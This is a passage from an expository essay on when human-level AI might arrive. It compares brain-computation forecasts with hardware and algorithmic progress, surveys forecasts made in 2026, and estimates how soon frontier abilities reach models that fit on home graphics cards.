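- Researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that part became sensitive to visual features.
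- People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch.
- When an injury destroys part of the cortex early in life, other areas can often take over its work.
- The cortex has a similar structure in all its regions, and even in different species.

Some older parts of the brain are less replaceable. People who lose the hippocampus, for example, can no longer learn new facts or remember new events. But Bostrom thought that most higher thinking takes place in the cortex, and that humans had split from their ape-like ancestors too recently for evolution to have added much detailed wiring there. He reasoned that researchers might need to learn only a little about the brain before they could build a similar learner, and so guessed that they would know enough by about 2012.

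Neuroscience had not provided the design by 2012, and it still hasn't. Developers built learning machines anyway, using backpropagation, the method Bostrom thought would not scale, to train networks with many billions of weights. Backpropagation needs correct answers to learn from, and developers supply them by having the model predict the next word or piece of a word in existing text, which already contains the answer. Engineers developed the initial structure of these networks, called the transformer, without first learning how a newborn's brain is wired. Bostrom was right, however, that a fairly uniform network can learn many different skills.

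His comparison with a child suggests another possible delay. A person takes about twenty years to grow up, and a machine that ran at the brain's speed and learned only by dealing with the people and things around it might take about as long. The software would then lag the hardware by about two decades, even if the learning rules and initial structure were ready when the hardware went on sale.

Language models mostly avoid this delay because thousands of chips can process different texts at the same time and developers can copy the finished model. The delay could remain for skills that nobody can learn from records. More chips don't help if it takes a year to find out whether a decision was good.

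### How long a lag do current forecasts imply?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. Its demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

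Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Half of an 80% chance is 40%, so these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts' date for a 50% chance would be later.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute notes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect AGI earlier than 2050, but it doesn't tell us how much earlier. Even if the experts are wrong about benchmarks, they could be right that benchmarks leave out much of what a professional does.

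In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. To qualify, a single system has to pass a short list of tests that includes a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. About 1,900 forecasters expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. That system has to pass a longer and tougher Turing test and also have the physical skill to assemble a model car.

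The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pays close attention to how long a task AI can complete. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures this as a time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026.

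A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven more doublings, so at that rate the horizon would reach a working year in the second half of 2028. That date is very uncertain because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Even a one-year horizon would not be enough to establish human-level AI, because most of METR's tasks involve software and a 50% success rate is too low for an employee to keep a job.

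The table also includes some forecasts from earlier sections. It uses 2025 as the hardware's arrival date because that year a $1,999 graphics card matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Software lag from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a short list of tests | 2028 | 3 years |
| Kurzweil | AI passes the Turing test | 2029 | 4 years |
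| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including physical assembly | 2032 | 7 years |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 9 years |
| AI researchers, survey published in 2026 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | 17 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 | 22 years |
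| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | 25 years |
| AI researchers, the same survey | Machines can fully take over every occupation | 2098 | 73 years |

Most of the expert surveys therefore imply a lag of a decade or more, while the Metaculus forecasts imply a shorter one. The definitions explain part of the difference, since a system could pass every test on a list long before it outperformed most professionals in every office job. All of these dates are for the first such system anywhere, which may need far more computing power than a home computer has.

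The lag also depends on the hardware estimate. If the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, a $2,000 card would not match it at 32-bit precision until about 2030 to 2033. There would then be almost no lag if the software arrived in 2032, the Metaculus date, and a lag of 17 to 20 years if it arrived in 2050, the experts' date. Home hardware is still far from having as much memory as Moravec estimates the brain has, so by that measure the software could easily come first.

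Supercomputers give a longer record than home computers. The fastest one passed Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, and 21 years later people still don't agree that human-level AI exists. The software may have been late, or that speed may never have been enough to develop it. If it wasn't enough, some of the apparent software lag was a wait for more hardware.

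## Does software progress depend on hardware?

The date when the software arrives depends partly on the price of hardware, though on hardware far more powerful than a home computer. Anyone who adds a software lag to a hardware date assumes instead that software improves independently of hardware. Moravec thought that programs improve about as fast as researchers get better computers, and later evidence gives this view considerable support. Better methods have contributed roughly as much to AI as faster machines have, but some of the most valuable methods help only on large computers. Developers also now create most of an AI system through training, which requires computation.

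### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's main evidence was that AI researchers went a long time without getting faster computers. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran on a computer of about 1 MIPS. Moravec blamed a lack of money. In the 1950s the few AI laboratories had the largest computers of the day. Their first reasoning and translation programs disappointed, and in the 1960s funders paid only for medium-sized machines. Military funding fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and researchers spent almost all of the 1970s on computers of just under 1 MIPS.

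In the 1980s, AI researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. A 1-MIPS computer cost about $100,000 early in the decade, $10,000 by the middle and $1,000 in 1990, so more and more researchers could have one to themselves. Moravec also attributed this choice to habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. After 1990, buying even cheaper machines would have saved little, and researchers began to buy faster ones. The power available to an AI program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. During those years, computers began to read print, recognize speech and drive robots cross-country.

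Some of Moravec's examples show how speed mattered. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so at 1 MIPS it would have needed almost five years. In computer vision, the method existed before the hardware that would make it useful. Programs could already find objects in a cluttered scene at 10 MIPS, but they took about an hour. Moravec estimated that a robot would need 10,000 MIPS for this, which would cut the hour to about four seconds.

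From 1960 onwards, IBM and other companies lent chess programmers their best machines because a winning program brought free publicity. Chess programs went from dreadful play in 1958 to beating Kasparov in 1997, while the rest of AI barely advanced for much of that time. This is what one would expect if a shortage of computing power was holding AI back.

But the record has other possible explanations. Poor results may have caused the shortage of computing, since in Moravec's account funders lost interest after the early programs disappointed. Researchers also changed their methods around 1990. Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recognizer, learned to detect words using hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers, so data and learning methods deserve some of the credit. Even in chess, where machines became able to examine ten million times as many move sequences, Moravec also acknowledged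 a handful of good ideas and careful tuning. His history makes a good case that AI needed faster computers, but it can't show how much of the progress came from them.

### Hardware and algorithms in six fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) tried to separate the contributions of software and hardware. She wrote the study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. She gathered competition results, ratings and published records from six fields. Where programs had run on the same hardware, any gain came from better algorithms. Elsewhere she subtracted the approximate effect of faster computers from the total progress.

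| Field | Progress | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | None, because the hardware was fixed |
| Games: chess | About 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale, for four decades | About half |
| Games: Go | About one handicap stone a year, for three decades | About half |
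| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by 5.5 digits a year, for two decades | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Large speed-ups | About half |
| Operations research: mixed integer programming (planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers) | Some programs doubled in speed every year | None, because the hardware was fixed |
| Machine learning | Accuracy rose by smaller and smaller steps | Not estimated |

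Overall, Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Performance in chess, Go and factoring improved fairly steadily over periods of a few years. This counts against the idea that software advances only through rare breakthroughs, at least on problems where progress is easy to measure.

The overall figure may be too high for a typical problem. Authors tend to write about algorithms that have improved a lot, and Grace warned that the physics and planning examples were noticed for this reason. She put more trust in competitions, whose organizers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. Her best evidence of this kind comes from the satisfiability competitions, where algorithms improved by 5–15% a year, much more slowly than hardware. Her evidence was also weakest for machine learning, the field that matters most for human-level AI.

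The study includes one example from machine learning that shows how hard it is to separate software progress from hardware progress. In October 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, compared with about 25% for everyone else. Yann LeCun, who had developed the kind of network they used, wrote in an email that the method was already established and that the team won because they had written an extremely efficient version for graphics chips. They could train a model in about a week on a single machine, and they spent eight months trying out ways to improve it. The result depended on new hardware, even though it looks like a software breakthrough on a chart of accuracy.

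### Why would the two advance together?

The economist Robin Hanson, who had seen a draft of Grace's study, thought the similar rates called for an explanation. Huge companies develop hardware through closely coordinated research, while algorithms come mostly from small groups who watch and copy one another. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, he considered four possible causes:

- Digital technologies may simply improve fast. But many of them don't.
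- Better software tools may speed up work on both. But neither field gives such tools much of the credit.
- Better algorithms may make each new generation of hardware possible. But that was not the story Hanson had heard.
- Better hardware may let researchers try out more ideas for algorithms, some of which turn out to work.

Hanson favoured the last explanation. He later added a variant, in which researchers already know the better algorithm but can't use it until computers are large enough. Suppose one method takes n² steps for a problem of size n, and another takes 1,000 × n steps. On a computer that can only handle problems up to size 100, the first method is ten times faster at that limit. At size 100,000, the second is a hundred times faster. Researchers with bigger computers would switch to the second method, and this would look like progress in algorithms even though the method was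 already known.

Hanson's explanation can be tested. By then hardware was gaining speed mainly by doing more work in parallel, so he expected parallel algorithms to keep improving at the old rate and step-by-step algorithms to improve more slowly. AI has since advanced mainly through neural networks running on graphics chips, which fits his first prediction but doesn't show whether progress in step-by-step algorithms slowed.

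In one of his own examples, computers became 43 million times faster at a standard production-planning task over 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Faster hardware may have made those algorithms possible, but the algorithms still added much more speed than the processors did.

### How fast are methods improving now?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in language models by how quickly the computation needed for a fixed result falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is the source of Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed for training falls about sixfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines training over a longer period. *The Price of Progress* covers the price of running finished models.

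| Estimate | What falls | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Training computation for a given ability | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the most efficient methods | The same | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Catching up with an existing benchmark score, 2023–2025 | Least training computation that any model needed | 16 to 60, depending on how one averages | 2 to 30,000 at different scores |
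| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Training computation, compared with a 2012 design | 2.1 | |
| *The Price of Progress*, all causes | Price of reaching a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 | 1.7 to 31 at different scores |
| *The Price of Progress*, better methods only | The same, after removing other causes | 3 | |

Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score, C. They then related this score to the training computation, F:

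C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is how much ability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same ability with exp(Δb/k) times less computation. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average value of k was 0.168, so developers could reach the same ability with exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times less computation each year.

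The wide range comes mostly from k. Measuring k requires models of different sizes trained with the same methods and data. Ho and colleagues had only three such families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models each. Taken alone, the LLaMA 2 models imply a fourfold fall a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 models imply a twentyfold fall.

In the same data, the ability of the leading models rose by 0.55 points a year. With training computation held constant, better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3 points a year, although the estimates run from 0.1 to 0.5. On the central figures, methods account for a little over half of the progress, roughly the share Grace found in chess and Go.

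Catching up goes faster than advancing the frontier. The figures of 16 and 60 measure how quickly the least training computation any model had used to reach a given score fell. A developer who is catching up can train on the outputs of stronger models and knows that the goal is achievable. Later models may also have more training on the kinds of question used in benchmarks, and many of them reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. We therefore can't infer from these rates how quickly anyone will reach an ability that no model has yet.

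*The Price of Progress* uses prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and counts every word or piece of a word that a model produced during a test, because a reasoning model can be cheap per word but expensive per answer. To isolate the effect of better methods, the paper follows open-weight models. Many companies can offer these models, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the paper finds that better methods improve efficiency about threefold a year. The total cost of running a benchmark still stayed level or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

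*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all imply costs halve every six to eight months. It rejects the two about training as misleading. It accepts the third, the threefold figure from *The Price of Progress*, but attributes most of it to distillation, the training of small models on the outputs of larger ones. If that is right, developers need the hardware to train expensive models before they can make cheap ones.

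Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that most software progress might come from better data rather than better algorithms, and that different assumptions can change some estimates almost tenfold. Patel and Han tested this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared improvements in model design since GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with improvements in training text. The early text was about 9 billion words and pieces of words from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later text came from pages that a trained program had selected from the whole web as most likely to help. Data contributed more in their test, though they considered it naive to conclude that work on model design had mattered much less.

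### Gains that appear only at large scale

An earlier study estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the improvements in a small modern language model with older versions and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, the total stayed below 100.

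They then compared the LSTM and the transformer at different sizes. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, while a transformer can process a whole passage in parallel during training. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They extrapolated that an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which was typical of a notable model in 2023.

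Dividing computation better between a larger model and more training text also helped more at large scale, where it gave a 3.7-fold gain. Measured in doublings, these two changes together make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. A further factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

At 10¹⁶ operations, by contrast, better methods may have reduced the computing needed by only a factor of 20. Moore's law would improve hardware by a factor of 32 over ten years. Hardware may therefore have improved faster than algorithms for developers with little computing power. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the apparently steady progress over time comes from growing computing budgets, which rose about 4.1-fold a year for notable models.

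The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is the baseline. Some newer transformers use only part of their weights for each word, which makes training about twice as efficient at any size. A series of these models trained on ever more computation appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but stays about twice as efficient when compared with an ordinary transformer. A fast historical rate therefore doesn't guarantee that today's methods will keep improving.

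These conclusions are extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million weights, hundreds of times fewer than the nine-billion-weight models that run on home computers, so a small error in the measured trend would considerably change the result at large scale. The work also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that reasoning models were equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation.

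Still, if they are even roughly right, hardware limits which methods researchers can discover. A method that helps only at large scale looks unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory with small computers might discard it. This is close to Hanson's explanation. It is also a reason to be cautious about Patel and Han's result, because a small test would understate the value of better model designs.

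### Software made by spending computation

The software's arrival is difficult to date separately from the hardware's, even in principle, because developers can get a model's weights only by training it on thousands of chips. If they can't afford the training, the software doesn't exist, however good their ideas are.

Moravec anticipated this change. When robot programs were a few hundred thousand bytes long, programmers wrote all of them by hand. By 1998 the programs had grown to tens of millions of bytes, and most of their content came from examples. Programs that read print had changed in the same way. At 10 MIPS they relied on hand-made descriptions of parts of letters, and above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces.

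His forecast that factories would use supercomputers to train programs for modest robots weakens his argument that AI had to wait for cheap hardware. A company can train a model once and sell millions of copies. A $20 million supercomputer costs $20 per copy if the company sells a million. Developers therefore had good reason to use very large computers long before a brain-equivalent machine cost $1,000.

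AI developers have increased the computation used in training mainly by spending more. By Epoch AI's figures, hardware price-performance grows only 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, so increasing training computation 4.1-fold a year takes far more money as well as better chips. Moravec attributed the slow progress of the decades before 1990 to a lack of money for computers, and the fast progress of recent years fits that explanation.

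A forecast of the software date should therefore start from the cost of training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train a model able to do what a brain does, whereas earlier forecasters had estimated when a computer could perform as much computation as a brain. Her estimates of the computation training would require ranged from the amount a brain performs between birth and adulthood to the amount involved in the whole of evolution.

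At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. A card that matches Moravec's lower estimate, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would need over 300 years to perform as many, even at peak speed. For a large developer, 10²⁴ operations is no longer much. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴. That model is not human-level, so with the methods of 2025, as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years was not enough to produce human-level AI.

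Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, her report put the chance of it at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Can an estimate of the brain give a date?

Yudkowsky rejected forecasting human-level AI from the brain's computation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay, written partly as an imaginary conversation with earlier forecasters, opens in 1988, when Moravec's book *Mind Children* projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the computation required depends on the methods used and falls as researchers find better ones, so studying the brain can't give a fixed figure. A brain and a program may also use computation so differently that the amount one needs doesn't indicate how much the other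 needs.

The forecasting formula shows how much this matters. If better methods divide the requirement H by a factor A each year, while price-performance still grows from today's C by a factor R, the wait becomes

T = log(H/C) / log(R × A)

If a developer can afford only a thousandth of the computing needed for training, its budget stays constant, and price-performance doubles every two years, it will have to wait about 20 years.

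| Requirement falls each year by a factor of | Wait |
|---|---|
| 1 (methods do not improve) | 20 years |
| 3 | 4.8 years |
| 6 | 3.2 years |
| 50 | 1.6 years |

Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for leading models, so the wait could be anywhere from 20 years to less than two, even if the brain estimate is exactly right. The formula also treats hardware and methods as independent, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, A would shrink without continued growth in developers' computing budgets.

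Cotra addressed this problem by letting the requirement fall over time, starting from measured rates of software progress that included those in Grace's study. She assumed somewhat slower progress because the measurements covered single, well-studied tasks, whereas human-level AI might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest against older forecasts such as Moravec's and Kurzweil's, which compared hardware with a fixed estimate of the brain's computing power.

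Her defenders also replied that the estimate works as a rough latest date, because if known methods would succeed with enough computation, better methods can only make the date earlier. Yudkowsky answered that a forecaster who knows which way an estimate is wrong should correct it. The defenders' argument also depends on known methods succeeding at some affordable scale, which nobody has shown.

Another reply is that Yudkowsky also needs some idea of the resources required if he wants to name a date. He largely accepts this. He thinks people can predict that human-level AI will come eventually, but almost never when, just as some people foresaw nuclear weapons but not that they would arrive in 1945. He did expect AI earlier than Cotra did, and according to *Biological Anchors* he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

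In a later post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra with seeing how much AI would gain from more computation when many of her critics did not. But he thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and says most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If so, her date was too late, as Yudkowsky expected. In 2026, however, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a median date of 2050, though they used a different definition and assumed that such AI arrives before 2100.

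## How soon do the abilities of the strongest AI systems reach home computers?

A home computer can match one of the strongest AI systems only after someone releases an equally able model small enough to fit on it. On benchmarks, this has recently taken six months to a year. It probably takes longer for work that requires obscure facts or many steps, because benchmarks tend to overstate what small models can do.

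### Measuring the lag

The main evidence is a study that Epoch AI published in August 2025. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson compared the best models of any kind with the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. For each of four measures, they fitted a straight line through each group's leading scores and calculated the average gap between the two lines in months.

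| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions from many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of benchmarks, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, in July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% with 32 billion weights, few enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

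The top three rows of the table overlap, since the Artificial Analysis index includes both of the other tests. LM Arena is more independent, and its lag is the longest. It rates models on the Elo scale used in chess, and the leading models were gaining 80 points a year. At that rate, a lag of 12.4 months is a gap of about 83 points, so voters would prefer the leading model's answer about 62% of the time. The home models were gaining faster, at 125 points a year, so the gap was shrinking.

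### What fits on a gaming card?

To decide which models a gaming card could run, Epoch AI added up three uses of its memory:

memory = weights + cache + overhead

Each weight takes 0.54 bytes, which is typical for models that store weights at about four bits. The cache holds intermediate results for the text the model has read and written so far, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token (a word or piece of a word). Epoch AI allowed 6.6 gibibytes (GiB, each about 7% larger than a gigabyte) for the cache, based on a text of about 8,000 tokens. Other software needs about 2 GiB.

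A 24-gigabyte card such as the RTX 4090 has about 22.4 GiB. A model with 27 billion weights just fits:

27 × 10⁹ × 0.54 bytes ≈ 13.6 GiB

13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 GiB

The same calculation for the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 gives a little over 40 billion weights, which Epoch AI rounded to 40 billion.

These limits depend heavily on quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits. At two bytes per weight, the RTX 5090 could hold only about 11 billion weights. Quantization also makes a model faster. At 0.54 bytes per weight, the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth allows a model with 40 billion weights to generate up to about 83 tokens a second.

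Rounding the weights more coarsely would make room for larger models but make their answers worse. An owner can also keep some of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory, which slows the model down. Epoch AI expected these methods to shorten the lag modestly. It took its benchmark scores from its own Benchmarking Hub, other evaluators and developers. If those scores are for models without four-bit quantization, the lags don't account for any loss of accuracy from quantization.

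The limits also depend on the length of the text. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI estimated that the cache would grow to 15 GiB at that length, leaving much less room for weights.

| | 24 GB card | 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 22.4 GiB | 29.8 GiB |
| Room for weights with 8,000 tokens of text | 13.8 GiB | 21.2 GiB |
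| Largest model | 27 billion weights | 40 billion weights |
| Room for weights with 20,000 tokens of text | 5.4 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Largest model | About 11 billion weights | About 25 billion weights |

The last row is somewhat pessimistic, because smaller models usually have smaller caches and programmers have ways to shrink them. Still, the average length of a reasoning model's answers was growing fivefold a year, and many of the best small models are reasoning models. A 32-billion-weight model may therefore fit on the card when answering a short question but run out of memory on a hard one.

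### Why do small models catch up?

Distillation accounts for some of the fastest gains. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used the outputs of R1, its large reasoning model, to train a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The new model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science problems. Alibaba's own chat model of the same size had scored 47% four months earlier. The gain was much smaller on MMLU-Pro, a test of general exam questions, where the score rose from 70% to 74%.

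Sparse models use only some of their weights for each token. In April 2025 Alibaba released two Qwen3 models of nearly equal size. One uses all of its 32 billion weights for every token and scored 67% on GPQA Diamond. The other, a sparse model, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights and scored 62%. The sparse model reads less than a tenth as many bytes per token, which makes it much faster on a home computer, but it takes up almost as much memory because any of its weights may be needed for the next token. Sparse models are therefore better suited to desktop computers with large but slow memory than to gaming cards.

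The most general reason is that developers are getting more ability out of each weight. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this as "capability density":

density = N̂ / N

A model's density is N̂/N, where N is the number of weights it has and N̂ is the number a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A model with 4 billion weights that scores as well as a 12-billion-weight reference model has a density of 3.

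To find N̂, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models, with between 5 million and 830 million weights, on varying amounts of text. They used these to work out how the models' errors in predicting correct answers fall as size and training text increase. They then used better-trained models to relate those errors to test scores. Working backwards from a model's score, they could calculate how large a reference model would have to be to match it after training on a trillion tokens.

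They applied the method to 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density rose from below 0.1 in February 2023, for Meta's first Llama model, to about 3 in 2024. It fitted the formula

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

where t is the time in days and A is about 0.0073. The doubling time is ln(2)/A, or 95 days. The team later put it at 3.5 months for the period from February 2023 to April 2025, as Tsinghua University reported in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

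If this trend held for every ability, a model as capable as the largest open-weight ones would fit on a 32-gigabyte card in about 17 months. The largest have about 1.6 trillion weights, 40 times the card's limit, and a fortyfold reduction takes 5.3 doublings of density. Better hardware would barely shorten the wait. When Xiao and colleagues combined their trend with chips that double in price-performance every 2.1 years, the doubling time fell only to 88 days, and memory has improved more slowly than speed.

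The estimate relies on a long extrapolation, because the reference models were far smaller than most of the models they were used to measure. The paper also warns that some developers train on material resembling the tests, which inflates their models' measured density.

Much of the measured gain came from training on more and better text. The first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that developers of open-weight models have increased the amount of training text per active weight 3.1-fold a year since 2022. The ratio is now about 20 times what a 2022 study recommended for getting the most from a training budget. Training on this much text costs the developer more but gives the user a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

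Xiao and colleagues also found that shrinking a large model usually lowers its density. They compared several models made by distillation or by pruning, which removes the less important parts of a network. Only one, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, was denser than the original. The researchers suspected that the others had not been trained enough after compression. DeepSeek's result is consistent with this finding, because DeepSeek kept the Qwen model at its full size and trained it further. The finding suggests that distillation works by adding good training material, and that shrinking a model gains little by itself.

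### Do benchmarks flatter small models?

Epoch AI's data show signs of the benchmark tuning it warned about. In August 2025 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-4B, a model with 4.2 billion weights. It scored 61% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, slightly above the 60% of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, however, Hunyuan-4B scored 52% and Claude scored 77%.

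The difference may be due to tuning, or to a small model having too little room for everything a broad exam covers. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argued that better methods can fit more reasoning skill into a given number of weights, but not more facts. For example, a model can't work out the year a minor museum opened from general knowledge, so it has to store the year, which takes about nine bits even if the approximate era is obvious. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of facts per weight, so a model with 40 billion weights has room for at most 10 to 20 gigabytes of facts.

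Li tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as which field a little-known computer scientist works in. Among 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Li then checked 100 models with known release dates to see whether newer ones recalled more than older ones of the same size. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For sparse models, the total number of weights predicted recall better than the number in use at a time.

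The result comes from a single preprint, and it may exaggerate the effect of size because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. Still, the lack of progress over time is striking, because reasoning scores at a fixed size rose quickly over the same years. A home model can partly make up for poor recall by searching the web or a stored encyclopedia, which helps most when it can identify what to search for. Li cites research in which looking up obscure facts worked where a model's own memory failed.

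### How far behind are open-weight models of any size?

AI on home computers lags the strongest systems partly because home computers can only run smaller models, and partly because companies that keep their weights private have a head start. Comparing larger open-weight models with closed ones shows how much of the lag comes from each. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points.

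The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. For each day, Epoch AI looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better than the best open one, given the uncertainty in both scores. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. That is close to an estimate from the index, where the leading score rises by about 14 points a year, so 8 points correspond to almost seven months.

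Epoch AI thinks the gap may be even larger than this, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

A similar comparison on the Artificial Analysis index gave a shorter lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, still well below the leading closed model's 60.

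The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability, so it did not have to rely on published scores. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the lag depended on the length of the task:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting one weakness in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.
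- On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with a newer closed model up to step 11 and then stalled.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. Two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI does not claim that open models will match those advances as quickly.

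Later tests also found a substantial gap. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the American models by a wide margin, possibly because it relied on distillation. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 7 months in hacking and about 7 months in interpreting photographs of half-assembled furniture.

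Most of these open models are far too large for a home computer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, a mid-sized model with 397 billion weights, takes up about 214 gigabytes at 0.54 bytes per weight, nearly seven times the memory of an RTX 5090. A model with 1.6 trillion weights takes up about 860 gigabytes. The four-month lag therefore applies to people with a large server, and people with one gaming card wait longer.

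### The home and phone models of 2026

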